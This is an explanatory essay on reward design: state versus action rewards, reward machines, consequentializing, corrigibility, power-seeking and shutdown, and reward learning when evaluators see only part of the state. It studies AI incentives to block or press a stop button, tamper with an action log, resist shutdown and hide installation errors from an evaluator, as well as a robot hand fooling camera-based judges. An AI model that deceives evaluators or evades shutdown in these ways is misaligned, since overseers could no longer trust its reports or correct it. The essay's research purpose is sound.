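One such objective is to limit effort. Designers of robot controllers often subtract a *control cost*, such as the square of the force the motors apply, to discourage wasteful or violent movement. A cart rolling at 2 metres per second may have just had a hard push or may have been coasting for a while. If the state contains only the cart's position and speed, r(s) can't distinguish the two cases. With a reward on successive states, the force can be calculated from the change in speed, but even that fails for an arm pressing against a wall, which stays still however hard it presses. The effort then affects the battery charge or the temperature of the motors instead. If the state includes a running total of the squared forces, r(s) can penalize effort exactly, as it did with the fuel meter. Battery charge would give only an approximation.

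A prohibition is harder to capture when violating it does no harm, as with the courier whose throws never break anything. The three-state description doesn't show such a throw, but a finer description can. If the designer describes the scene ten times a second, a thrown parcel is in the air for several steps, and r(s) can assign those steps a low reward.

The observable effects of a statement may not show whether it was honest. Suppose a courier that set out late tells the customer that traffic held it up. The message may stay in a log, and the customer may believe it, but neither shows that the courier lied, because a courier that had really been stuck could honestly say the same thing. r(s) can penalise lies only if s includes a record of what the courier knew when it spoke. Rewarding the courier whenever the customer has true beliefs is simpler, but it is a different objective, because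 it would penalise an honest mistake and fully reward a lie that the customer saw through.

The state can show that a courier has disobeyed an instruction to stop, because it can record that someone has pressed the stop button and that the wheels are still turning. However, the reward can also give the courier an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose a working courier gets a reward of 1 per step and a stopped one gets b. With a discount factor of 0.9, working forever is worth 10 and staying stopped forever is worth 10b. If b is below 1, the courier does better by keeping people away from the button, and if b is above 1, it does better by getting someone to press it. If b is exactly 1, it gains nothing from doing either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button. A reward on actions can penalise blocking or pressing the button, but only in the ways that the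 designer anticipated.

The way an agent does something is usually visible while it is doing it. For example, a tray is level or tilted at each moment, so a reward that scores every state along the way can favour carrying it level. A reward that scores only the final state would not penalise tilting unless something spilled.

### Writing the act into the state

In several of these cases the trace was missing because of how the designer described the situation. Someone could therefore object that leaving actions out of the reward never costs anything:

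1. The designer decides what the state contains.
2. The designer can have every act recorded as the agent performs it and make the record part of the next state.
3. A reward on states can depend on anything in the state, including the record.
4. So, for any reward on actions, there is a reward on the extended states that gives every policy the same return.

The conclusion is correct, and the proof is short. Let the extended state at step t be

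xₜ = (sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ),

which contains the previous state, the action the agent took there and the present state. At the start the first two entries are blank. The environment behaves as before, except that it also overwrites the record at each step. Now define a reward on extended states by

R(xₜ) = r(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ,

with R = 0 when the record is blank. The agent receives the reward for each action one step late, so discounting multiplies it by an extra γ, and the division by γ cancels this:

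Σ γᵗ R(xₜ) from t = 1 = Σ γᵏ r(sₖ, aₖ) from k = 0.

With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 for throwing becomes a penalty of 1/0.9 for being in a state whose record shows that the courier has just thrown the parcel. Carrying is still worth 9, but a harmless throw is now worth 9 − 0.9 × (1/0.9) = 8, so the courier carries the parcel.

The two policies no longer have identical state occupancies, because the record splits "delivered" into several states. From the gate, one policy goes straight to "delivered, just carried" and the other goes straight to "delivered, just thrown". Each spends 0.9 units of discounted time in the state it reaches.

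The record includes the previous state because the same command can deserve different rewards in different states. For example, throwing can deserve one reward when the agent is holding a parcel and another when it is holding a ball for the customer's dog. Since the extended state also contains the present state, the construction works for transition rewards as well. In practice, an episode must not end before the agent receives the reward for its last action. If the designer stops counting rewards as soon as a parcel arrives, the penalty for throwing it is never counted.

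### What the record costs

The weak point is that the designer is free to choose the state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* takes the environment's states and actions as given. In answer to a question about rewards on whole histories, its appendix says that the state space might also have to change. Whether r(s) can express a task depends on how the state is described. If that description is fixed, leaving out actions can make some tasks impossible to express. If the designer can extend it freely, the question becomes whether some other environment has a suitable r(s), and the construction shows that one always does.

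The reward model must also receive the record of the action. If its only input is a camera frame, a register in the simulator's memory has no effect on the reward it assigns. If the designer includes the register in the input, the model does receive the action, one step late. A grader that reads a software agent's action log likewise receives the actions after they are taken.

The record also enlarges the state space. The mug example had three states, but with the record eleven can occur: the mug on the table at the start, and ten combinations of a previous state, an action and a present state. A reward on those states has eleven numbers to learn, compared with nine for an ordinary r(s, a). For a robot arm with seven joints, the angles and speeds make 14 numbers, and the record adds another 21. Recording entire histories would enlarge the state space much more, since three actions allow 59,049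 different sequences in ten steps.

The most serious drawback is that the restriction to r(s) no longer serves its purpose, which was to keep the learner from rewarding the carrying movement itself. Once the state includes a record of the robot's actions, the learner can reward any state in which the robot has just carried the mug. Every r(s, a) then counts as state-only, so the restriction excludes none of them. A designer who wants some protection can record only the acts that matter, such as throws.

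### Remembering selected events

Reward machines, small automata that run alongside the environment, are selective in this way. In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the designer lists the relevant events and writes a labelling function that returns the ones that occur at each step. In their example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its initial state until the robot reaches the coffee, then moves to a second state, in which reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration at any point ends the task with no reward.

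The machine's state and the environment's state together form a larger state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every policy has the same expected return in this combined environment as in the original with the machine attached. So a reward machine also extends the state, but with a much smaller record. The courier needs only two machine states, "no throw yet" and "has thrown", and delivered parcels earn a reward only in the first. This doubles the number of states, however long the shift lasts.

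However, the labelling function still takes the action as an input, along with the state and the next state, and needs it to label a harmless throw. If the function received only states, the machine would stay in "no throw yet" forever.

A reward machine's memory is also finite. It can enforce "at most three throws per shift", because it only needs to count to four, but it can't enforce "never more throws than carries" over an unlimited shift, because the difference between the two counts can grow without bound. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting visits to a state as an example of what these machines cannot do.

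### What the agent could have done

Some objectives concern actions that the agent never takes, so showing the reward model the agent's actions doesn't help capture them. Skalse and Abate call these *modal tasks* and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". A courier can obey this instruction without ever going back, as long as the route back stays open.

Suppose two buildings have the same rooms and the courier has the same commands in both, but in one of them the cellar door locks behind it. If the courier enters the cellar in each building, its record is identical, but it has broken the instruction only in the building where the door locks. Skalse and Abate therefore let a modal reward depend on the dynamics as well as on the state and action. A simple modal reward gives 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the start is unreachable.

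Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can reproduce a modal one in any single environment, because the designer can work out which states are traps and give them low rewards. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the dynamics makes no real difference. If a cellar door locks behind the agent, adding that fact to the state would help, but the designer would have to know about the lock. Skalse and Abate object that listing the traps by hand defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to pursue tasks in unfamiliar environments.

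They also note that a robot trained in simulation may learn to pass very close to danger if the simulation understates the risk. A modal task, such as avoiding states from which the robot could quickly reach an unsafe one, leaves a margin for error.

The stop button raises the same issue. Whether people can stop the courier depends on what would happen if they pressed the button. If nobody presses it all day, the log of button presses is empty whether the button works or the courier has disconnected it.

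### The same move in moral philosophy

Philosophers have argued about a very similar construction. According to *consequentialism*, an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Critics point to acts that seem to have the best outcome but are clearly wrong, such as a judge convicting an innocent man to prevent a riot. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) describes a standard reply, in which the consequentialist counts the violation of the man's rights as part of the outcome, so convicting him no longer has the best outcome.

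In 1993 the philosopher James Dreier gave a general recipe, which Brown quotes, for building whatever features of an act a moral theory treats as relevant into the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. This is called *consequentializing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that it is now standard to define an act's outcome as everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, including the act itself. Including the act in the outcome serves the same purpose for moral theories as the record did in the courier example.

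The encyclopedia also describes a case where the simple recipe fails. Intuitively, Abe shouldn't break his promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But if broken promises are bad outcomes, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his. Consequentializers usually respond by letting the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person, so that Abe gives special weight to his own promises.

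The courier has the same problem if its record doesn't show who threw each parcel. With a penalty for every thrown parcel, it would throw one to stop two colleagues from throwing theirs. Penalising only its own throws fixes this, but the courier would still throw one parcel now to avoid throwing two on the next step, because a penalty of 1 is smaller than the discounted penalty of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. For an absolute ban, Dreier's recipe puts avoiding the forbidden act above everything else. Skalse and Abate's result on combining objectives implies that no Markov reward can rank all policies this way, except in degenerate cases. A large enough penalty can still make never throwing optimal for the courier.

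Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible theory can be restated in this form. Brown disagrees. He defines consequentialism as broadly as he can and still finds three conditions that some familiar theories violate, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance. Consequentialism rules out moral dilemmas because any ranking of a finite set of options puts at least one at the top, so it can't reproduce a theory that sometimes makes every available option wrong. Rewards have the same limitation, because at least one of the courier's actions is always optimal. Agent neutrality seems to exclude the person-relative rankings that consequentializers usually rely on, so the disagreement is partly about what to call consequentialism.

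In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder (2017) considers whether philosophers should restate theories this way a more important question than whether they can. One drawback, which Brown points out, is that if every theory counts as consequentialist, "an act is right if it maximises the good" means little more than "an act is right if it is right". The same objection applies to calling every reward state-only.

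Another drawback is that a consequentialist who ranks killing as worse than letting die gives up what made consequentialism attractive. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that its appeal comes from a view of action on which only outcomes matter, so killing and letting die are equivalent.

The restated theory also gives different reasons why acts are right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory in which lying is wrong because God forbids it. In the restated version, lying is wrong because outcomes that contain the lie rank lower. A reward designer may not care about this difference while the environment stays fixed, since the agent behaves the same way under either version.

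### Future states and whole histories

AI alignment researchers have had their own version of this debate. It starts from *coherence arguments*, according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for no gain, so a very capable agent should look as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function.

*Consequentialism and corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) discusses a well-known example in which a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and keeps going. This wastes money if the customer cares only about which pizza to eat, but it is cheap entertainment for a customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. The example has the same structure as the roundabout, with pizzas in place of exits.

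Shah (2018) generalises the point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showing that any policy perfectly maximises some utility function. If h is the history so far, one such function is U(h, a), which equals 1 if the policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind. We therefore can't infer anything about an agent's behaviour from knowing only that it maximises some utility over histories that include its actions. Shah says that the theory can be more informative if utilities are about snapshots of the world, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utilities will be.

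*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021) also argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Both replies can grant that the twitching robot maximises something and still hold that coherence makes goal-directed behaviour more likely.

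Byrnes doubts that an AI can be made *corrigible* by preferences purely about the state of the world long after it has acted. A corrigible AI lets people switch it off or change its goals, repairs its off-switch if it breaks, and doesn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to. As an alternative, he sketches an AI that scores each plan on whether there will be lots of paperclips, a stock example of an arbitrary goal, and whether humans will remain in control. The second score has to cover the whole course of the plan, because a plan that takes control away from people and gives it back much later could lead to the same final state as one that never takes it. Byrnes would keep preferences about the distant future, which he thinks a powerful AI will need, and add preferences of other kinds.

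r(s) scores every state along the way, so this isn't directly an argument against it. A reward of 1 for each step in which people are in control would penalise taking control away temporarily, but other rewards could outweigh the penalty. With γ = 0.9, losing control for the first five steps reduces the discounted return by about 4.1, and enough paperclips would make up for that.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that states contain records. If a logbook lists every event, a preference about what happens can be a preference about what the logbook says at the end. Byrnes replies that the AI will tamper with the logbook if it can, and that if it can't, its preferences are really about the history and the logbook is only an implementation detail. He concedes that because the laws of physics are reversible, even a preference for telling the truth in the present corresponds in principle to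 some ranking of final states, but that ranking would be unfathomably complicated.

The courier's record is also vulnerable to tampering. In the mathematical construction, the environment always records the action correctly. On a real robot, the record is a file, and a courier that can edit the file can throw the parcel and record the action as "carried".

Another objection in the comments is that corrigibility would be hard to specify whatever form the preferences take, and that a planner might find plans that just fool the check for it. Byrnes answers that the concept would be part of the AI's own understanding of its plans, not an external detector. But he still sees an important open problem in what happens when the concept breaks down in unfamiliar situations.

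### Counting the ways to stay switched on

Whether a utility function scores states or histories also affects a common argument about power. Many goals are easier to achieve with more options, so a capable agent might try to keep its options open and avoid being switched off, whatever its goal. The AI researcher Alex Turner has examined how much this tendency depends on what the utility function scores.

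A small example reproduces the pattern he found. A courier first chooses whether to switch itself off. If it stays on, it picks the left or right lane at each of three steps and then stays forever in the lane it picked last. If it switches off, its screen stays blank and further commands have no effect. We draw a utility for each possible outcome independently from the same continuous distribution and calculate how often switching off is best.

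| What the utility scores | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | Chance that switching off is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of observations | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| The final state | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| The sequence of observations and commands | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

Turner compares rearranged versions of each utility function instead of drawing utilities at random. He finds that optimal agents have a strong tendency to stay on when utilities score observation histories, and a moderate one when rewards are assigned to states. They have no such tendency when utilities score histories that include actions, and their behaviour then tends to look like random twitching.

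Giving a reward model the action does not necessarily remove the incentive to stay on. The chance of 1/2 requires a utility function that can assign an arbitrary score to each complete sequence of commands, but a reward r(s, a) scores one step at a time. Suppose the courier maximizes its long-run average reward and can still issue either command in its final state. It has two state-action pairs to choose from if it is off and four if it is on, so switching off is best with probability 2/6, or 1/3, the same as for a reward on states.

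Scoring an agent on histories instead of final states does not make it safer in general, since its tendency to stay on is strongest when it is scored on observation histories. If Byrnes's proposal works, it will be because of what "humans will remain in control" means, not because it refers to a history.

These calculations are about large sets of utility functions, and people don't choose objectives at random. Turner later called his own result practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies aren't optimal and because a reward function is used to update a network during training, which doesn't make it the network's goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it predicts much, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they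 give.

Preferences over histories can also be designed with shutdown in mind. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A courier trained this way would prefer an eight-hour shift with twenty deliveries to an eight-hour shift with ten, but would have no preference between either shift and one that someone cuts short after an hour. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is, and he argues that it would be useful without resisting shutdown.

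No return can represent these preferences, even if the reward depends on actions or the state contains a complete record. A return assigns one number to each trajectory. The short shift would need the same number as both long shifts, but the long shifts must have different numbers because the courier prefers one to the other.

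## When the reward model sees an observation and not the state

A reward on states can penalise breakages because the state includes whether the parcel is intact, but a camera above the door may show only a closed box. Reward models for robots often take images like this as input, so results about r(s) may not apply to them.

### States that look alike

If each state s produces a single observation O(s), an observation-only reward gives s the reward r(O(s)). This is still a reward on states, but any two states that produce the same observation must get the same reward, whatever the agent did to reach them. If the sensor is noisy, two states that produce each reading with the same probability get the same reward on average.

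r(o) therefore can't express any task that r(s) can't, including the clockwise patrol. It also can't express some tasks that r(s) can, because they need different rewards for states that look alike. If a courier has to wait on the fourth floor of a building where every landing looks the same, r(s) needs only a reward of 1 for being on the fourth floor. r(o) gives the same reward on every landing, so the courier does just as well by stopping at the first.

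Now suppose a thrown parcel always lands with its box closed and undamaged, even when the contents break. The courier's three states then produce only two pictures, one of the courier at the gate and one of a box at the door. The discounted time that the camera shows a box at the door is the sum of the occupancies of the two states with a box there.

| Policy | Intact at the door | Broken at the door | Box at the door on camera | Return under r(o) |
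|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Throw, breaks 20% of the time | 7.2 | 1.8 | 9 | 9 |
| Throw, always breaks | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the reward is 1 for each step in which the camera shows a box at the door, throwing is worth 9 again, as it was when throws were harmless. If carrying takes two steps, it is worth only 8.1, so the courier throws every parcel, however many break. The owner can no longer deter throwing by lowering the reward for a broken parcel, because broken and intact parcels get the same reward.

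### What commands and recent frames can restore

The picture doesn't show whether the parcel broke, but thrown parcels break 20% of the time, which lowers the reward by an average of 1.8 per throw. A reward model that receives the throw command can subtract 1.8 for each throw, which brings the value of throwing down to 7.2, the same as under the original reward on states. More generally, seeing actions helps a reward model when different actions in situations that look the same lead to different probabilities for whatever the picture leaves out.

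Like the flat penalty for tossing the mug, this one is right only on average, so the courier gets the same penalty for a lucky throw as for an unlucky one. A courier that hears glass break would gain nothing by fetching a replacement, because the penalty for the throw would stay the same.

Another remedy is to give the reward model several recent images at once, called a *frame stack*. A single image of a parcel just above the doorstep doesn't show whether the courier is lowering it or has thrown it. In two images taken a tenth of a second apart, a parcel moving at 0.2 metres per second shifts by 2 centimetres and one moving at 5 metres per second shifts by 50. The model can estimate speed from two frames and change of speed from three. A frame stack can be more informative than the command, since a hard throw and a soft one may look different even if the command for both is "throw".

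However, a stack of four frames taken a tenth of a second apart spans only 0.3 seconds, so once the box has been at the door for a second, every frame shows the same still box. The model can penalise the flight as it happens but can't determine later how the box got there. Resolving some ambiguities requires a longer history. For example, an image of a robot arm holding a cup above a table could come just after picking the cup up or just before putting it down. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) conditions a robot reward model on earlier history to address this kind of ambiguity.

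Neither commands nor frames help when the fault is hidden and unrelated to the courier's actions. Suppose one parcel in ten is already broken when the courier picks it up. The courier can feel the pieces rattle, but the camera shows an ordinary box. The owner gives a reward of 1 per step for an intact parcel at the door, −1 per step for a broken one and 0 for one the courier sends back. Delivering every parcel is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 9 = 7.2, while sending back the ones that rattle is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

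A reward model that receives pictures and commands must give the same total to every delivery and the same total to every return. If deliveries score higher, the courier scores highest by delivering everything, and if returns score higher, by returning everything. If they tie, sorting the parcels scores no better than any other policy.

The problem arises when the agent can detect or influence something that the reward model can't. If the courier couldn't feel the rattle either, no policy could sort the parcels, so a reward of 0.8 per step for a box at the door would give every policy the right expected return.

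### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early work on learning from comparisons, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing the clips took this for success.

The trick works because an image doesn't record depth. A camera records a point at sideways distance X and depth Z at a position proportional to X/Z. A fingertip 5 centimetres to the side and half a metre away therefore appears in the same place as an object 10 centimetres to the side and a metre away. More frames from the same camera wouldn't necessarily help if the hand stayed in front of the object. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

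The joint commands would have shown whether the robot ever tried to close its fingers, but not whether anything was between them, because the command is the same in both cases. Measured joint angles would have been more useful because they give the hand's position in space, and fingers that close on an object usually stop sooner than fingers that close on air. Contact sensors at the fingertips would have read zero for a hand hovering in front of the object, but they also register contact when a hand presses its fingers together. Measuring the load on the wrist when the arm lifts would settle most cases.

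Giving these readings only to the reward model would not have been enough. Training fits the model to evaluators' answers, so if evaluators rate fake grasps as highly as real ones, the best fit is a reward that ignores contact. Either the evaluators need the readings too, or the training procedure has to account for what they couldn't see.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the state

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains an agent on a reward learned from human judgements. In the paper's model, the agent sees the full state, but the evaluator sees only observations. Both the true reward and the observations depend on the state and not on the action.

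After seeing an attempt, the evaluator assigns a probability to each sequence of states that could have produced those observations. Lang and colleagues call these probabilities the evaluator's belief. They assume that the evaluator averages the return over this belief and then chooses between attempts according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the averages in place of the true returns. Ordinary RLHF does not account for this averaging. If each state always produces the same observation, then even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to maximise the average, or apparent return, which is how good the attempt looks to the evaluator.

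The *overestimation error* of an attempt is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the same with the two returns swapped. Lang and colleagues use these to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
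- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return. The agent gives something up in order to make a good impression.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. They prove that if the best-looking policy and the truly best policy are different, in the sense that neither is also best by the other measure, then the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short, because for every policy

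apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation.

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy but a lower true return. Its overestimation minus its underestimation must therefore be larger than the truly best policy's, so its overestimation is higher or its underestimation is lower. The theorem classifies the ways RLHF can fail here, but it doesn't show how often the best-looking policy is the wrong one.

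### An installation judged from its log

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can run the CUDA installer normally or run it with error messages discarded, in which case a failure leaves nothing in the log. Hiding a failure carries a further penalty, which we set to 1.

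Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log shows only that the drivers were installed, the agent may have stopped there (a return of 1) or may have hidden a CUDA failure (a return of 1 − 6 = −5). An evaluator who considers these equally likely gives the log an apparent return of −2. A failure that appears in the log has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, so the evaluator rates a hidden failure above a visible one.

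| Policy after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. Hiding errors gets the agent more reward unless the evaluator puts the probability of concealment above 5/6. In experiments with a simulated evaluator, Lang and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour switched at exactly this threshold.

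Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, with a true return of 1. If the evaluator believes that a silent log conceals a failure with probability 90%, stopping has an apparent return of −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged has a true and apparent return of −2.5, which makes it look like the best option. The agent therefore overjustifies, attempting an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

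Seeing the commands would solve both problems. The evaluator could see the instruction that discards errors and distinguish an agent that stopped from one that hid a failure, so the apparent return would equal the true one. This example supports including actions more strongly than the courier example does, because the courier's throw command reveals only the probability of breakage. However, the evaluator would have to notice the instruction, and Lang and colleagues expect real logs to contain thousands of lines.

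### Recovering the true return

When evaluators see everything and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every attempt up to an additive constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. Lang and colleagues also ask what can be learned from comparisons when the evaluator sees only part of the state but the training procedure knows the evaluator's belief exactly.

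Let G be the true return, which assigns a number to each sequence of states. Let B be the operation that averages returns over the evaluator's belief, so that BG gives the apparent return for each sequence of observations. They prove that another return function G̃ fits all the comparisons exactly when

G̃ = G + G' + c,

where c is a constant and G' meets two conditions. It must be the return of some reward on states, and BG' must be zero, meaning that it averages to zero whatever the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G' the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, comparisons determine the true return up to a constant, as they do with full observation.

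In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent chose to discard errors, since there were no errors to show. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, adding 100 to the reward for success with errors discarded and subtracting 100 from the reward for ordinary success changes none of the evaluator's choices. But an agent trained on the altered reward would always discard errors.

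In the other example, an agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, the numerical library NumPy. By default the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails, so a log that doesn't mention it could mean that the agent installed NumPy successfully or never tried. The returns of these two sequences are still unambiguous, because the other logs determine the returns of all the remaining sequences. Since returns are sums of rewards on states, those returns determine the returns of the two sequences that look alike.

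Lang and colleagues tested both examples in two settings each, with a simulated evaluator whose belief they knew. Ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four settings. Accounting for the evaluator's belief produced the optimal policy in three, including both NumPy settings. It failed in one CUDA setting because of the remaining ambiguity, and they attribute its success in the other to luck.

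Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief leads to only a small error in the inferred return. But in practice, nobody knows a real evaluator's belief, which may differ from person to person, and people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a complex system. They suggest modelling people's expectations about the features that matter to the reward, or letting evaluators question the agent.

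They also mention mixing expensive judgements based on full observation with cheap ones based on partial observation. The courier's owner could open one box in ten at random and make the penalty for a broken parcel ten times as large, which keeps the expected penalty the same as if the owner opened every box. Unlike the penalty for throwing, this penalty also gives the courier a reason to send back parcels that rattle.

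### Judging robots from video

Robotics researchers increasingly use *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input and produce text, to judge whether a robot has succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes how the verdict may serve as a reward, a filter for training data, a score for comparing policies or a signal to try again. The systems that use the verdict usually treat it as correct.

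The inputs are typically images and a written task. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains models that take a task description and a video of the whole attempt and output a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). According to *ProcVLM* (2026), the reward model Robometer takes a video and an instruction, while Robo-Dopamine compares images from several cameras to estimate the robot's progress between them. The tests in *ProcVLM* typically used between 1 and 16 consecutive frames from about one second of video. That is enough to show motion but may leave out the moment when something went wrong.

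Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 examples from real robots, with scores that people had checked. The best was their own 8-billion-parameter model, whose scores were off by 0.665 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691 and GPT-5 by 0.811. Accuracy varied widely between sets of recordings. GPT-5's average error ranged from about 0.3 on some sets to nearly 1.4 on another.

They then used the scores to train a robot arm on two tasks and tested each resulting policy 20 times.

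| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

So a reward from video can be useful. The remaining gap between 50% and 75% may be partly luck, since it amounts to only five successes out of 20. But in separate simulations, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

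Navasardyan and colleagues report less favourable results. They gathered 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each had succeeded. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. It dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Lee and colleagues made RoboReward 8B by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, but it scored 0.62 on this benchmark, below the original model's 0.675. On their own benchmark, the same fine-tuning had reduced the average error from 0.892 to 0.665. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two studies use different measures. However, all five specialised detectors in FailBench scored below their base models. The likely explanation is that fine-tuning improves performance on data like the training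 data and harms it elsewhere.

Published accuracy can also mislead when most of the test cases are failures. RoboFAC-7B, a specialised detector, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a set in which 79.7% of attempts had failed. On a balanced sample of 60 attempts, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

Early in training, when most attempts fail, a fairly accurate judge can still pass more failures than successes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts and the judge is right 77% of the time on successes and failures alike. It passes about 8 of the successes and 21 of the failures, so nearly three-quarters of the attempts it passes are failures. Training can still work despite these random mistakes, because a success is more likely to pass than a failure. A systematic mistake, like the one about the grasping hand, is more likely to make training fail, because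 the agent can learn to produce the failures that pass.

### Failures that pass as successes

The mistakes seem systematic. *VLAW* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to judge 16-frame videos, found that asking a yes-or-no question produced too many false successes. Accepting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced them. A stricter threshold also tends to reject more real successes, and it can't distinguish a success from a failure if both produce the same video.

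Navasardyan and colleagues examined some of the errors by hand, mostly those of Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model, though they warn that this was not a statistical sample. In one recording, a robot's jaws never closed on a bunch of grapes, but from one camera the grapes appeared to be between the jaws, much like the object in OpenAI's case. Two other cameras showed the grapes still on the table. The model received all three views and labeled the attempt a success.

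In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but the model's written check described the apple as clearly visible inside it. No r(o) could distinguish states that produce identical images, but these images showed that the apple was not in the bowl. Adding inputs may help little if the model makes poor use of those it already has.

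Longer reasoning didn't appear to help either, since wrong answers came with more written reasoning than right ones. Cropping the picture helped a little. When Gemini 3 Flash first chose the region that would settle the outcome and then judged only that region, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

The models struggled most when success depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. On recordings of such assembly tasks, no model in the main comparison scored above 0.60, and the average was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The relevant detail may occupy only a few dozen pixels, and the gripper may hide it completely.

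Force and touch are the obvious inputs to add. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the models only images and instructions because people normally use such detectors this way. The results therefore don't show how much those signals would help, which the team proposes to test next.

Some failure detectors use the robot's actions. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a 2024 system called Sentinel, which checks whether a policy's actions are consistent over time to catch erratic behaviour, and uses a vision-language model to detect when the robot is making no progress. Detectors that monitor a policy's actions or internal signals are mainly meant to stop or retry an attempt in progress. They are also specific to the policy they monitor, whereas a judge that works from video can in principle assess any robot.

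When a peg stops a millimetre short, the robot's commands alone might do little to help the reward model detect the failure, because the robot may send the same commands whether or not the peg goes in. A force sensor in the wrist could detect the difference, since a peg that catches on the rim of the hole meets resistance sooner than one that slides to the bottom.

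## Reusing a learned reward when the environment changes

A force reading helps a reward model recognise an inserted peg on the robot that supplied the training data. But people often want to reuse a learned reward elsewhere, perhaps in another kitchen or with a different arm, and there an extra input can do harm. The action is the clearest example. The mug robot that was rewarded for the carrying movement put the mug in the bin when that movement ended over the bin. Learning from demonstrations tends to produce rewards of this kind.

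### Potential shaping

Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. *Potential shaping* adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state:

r̂(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s') when it enters s' and loses Φ(s') when it leaves, one step later. Discounting multiplies the second amount by another γ, so the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, because the agent starts there and gains nothing for entering it. This term is the same for every policy, so the optimal policy doesn't change.

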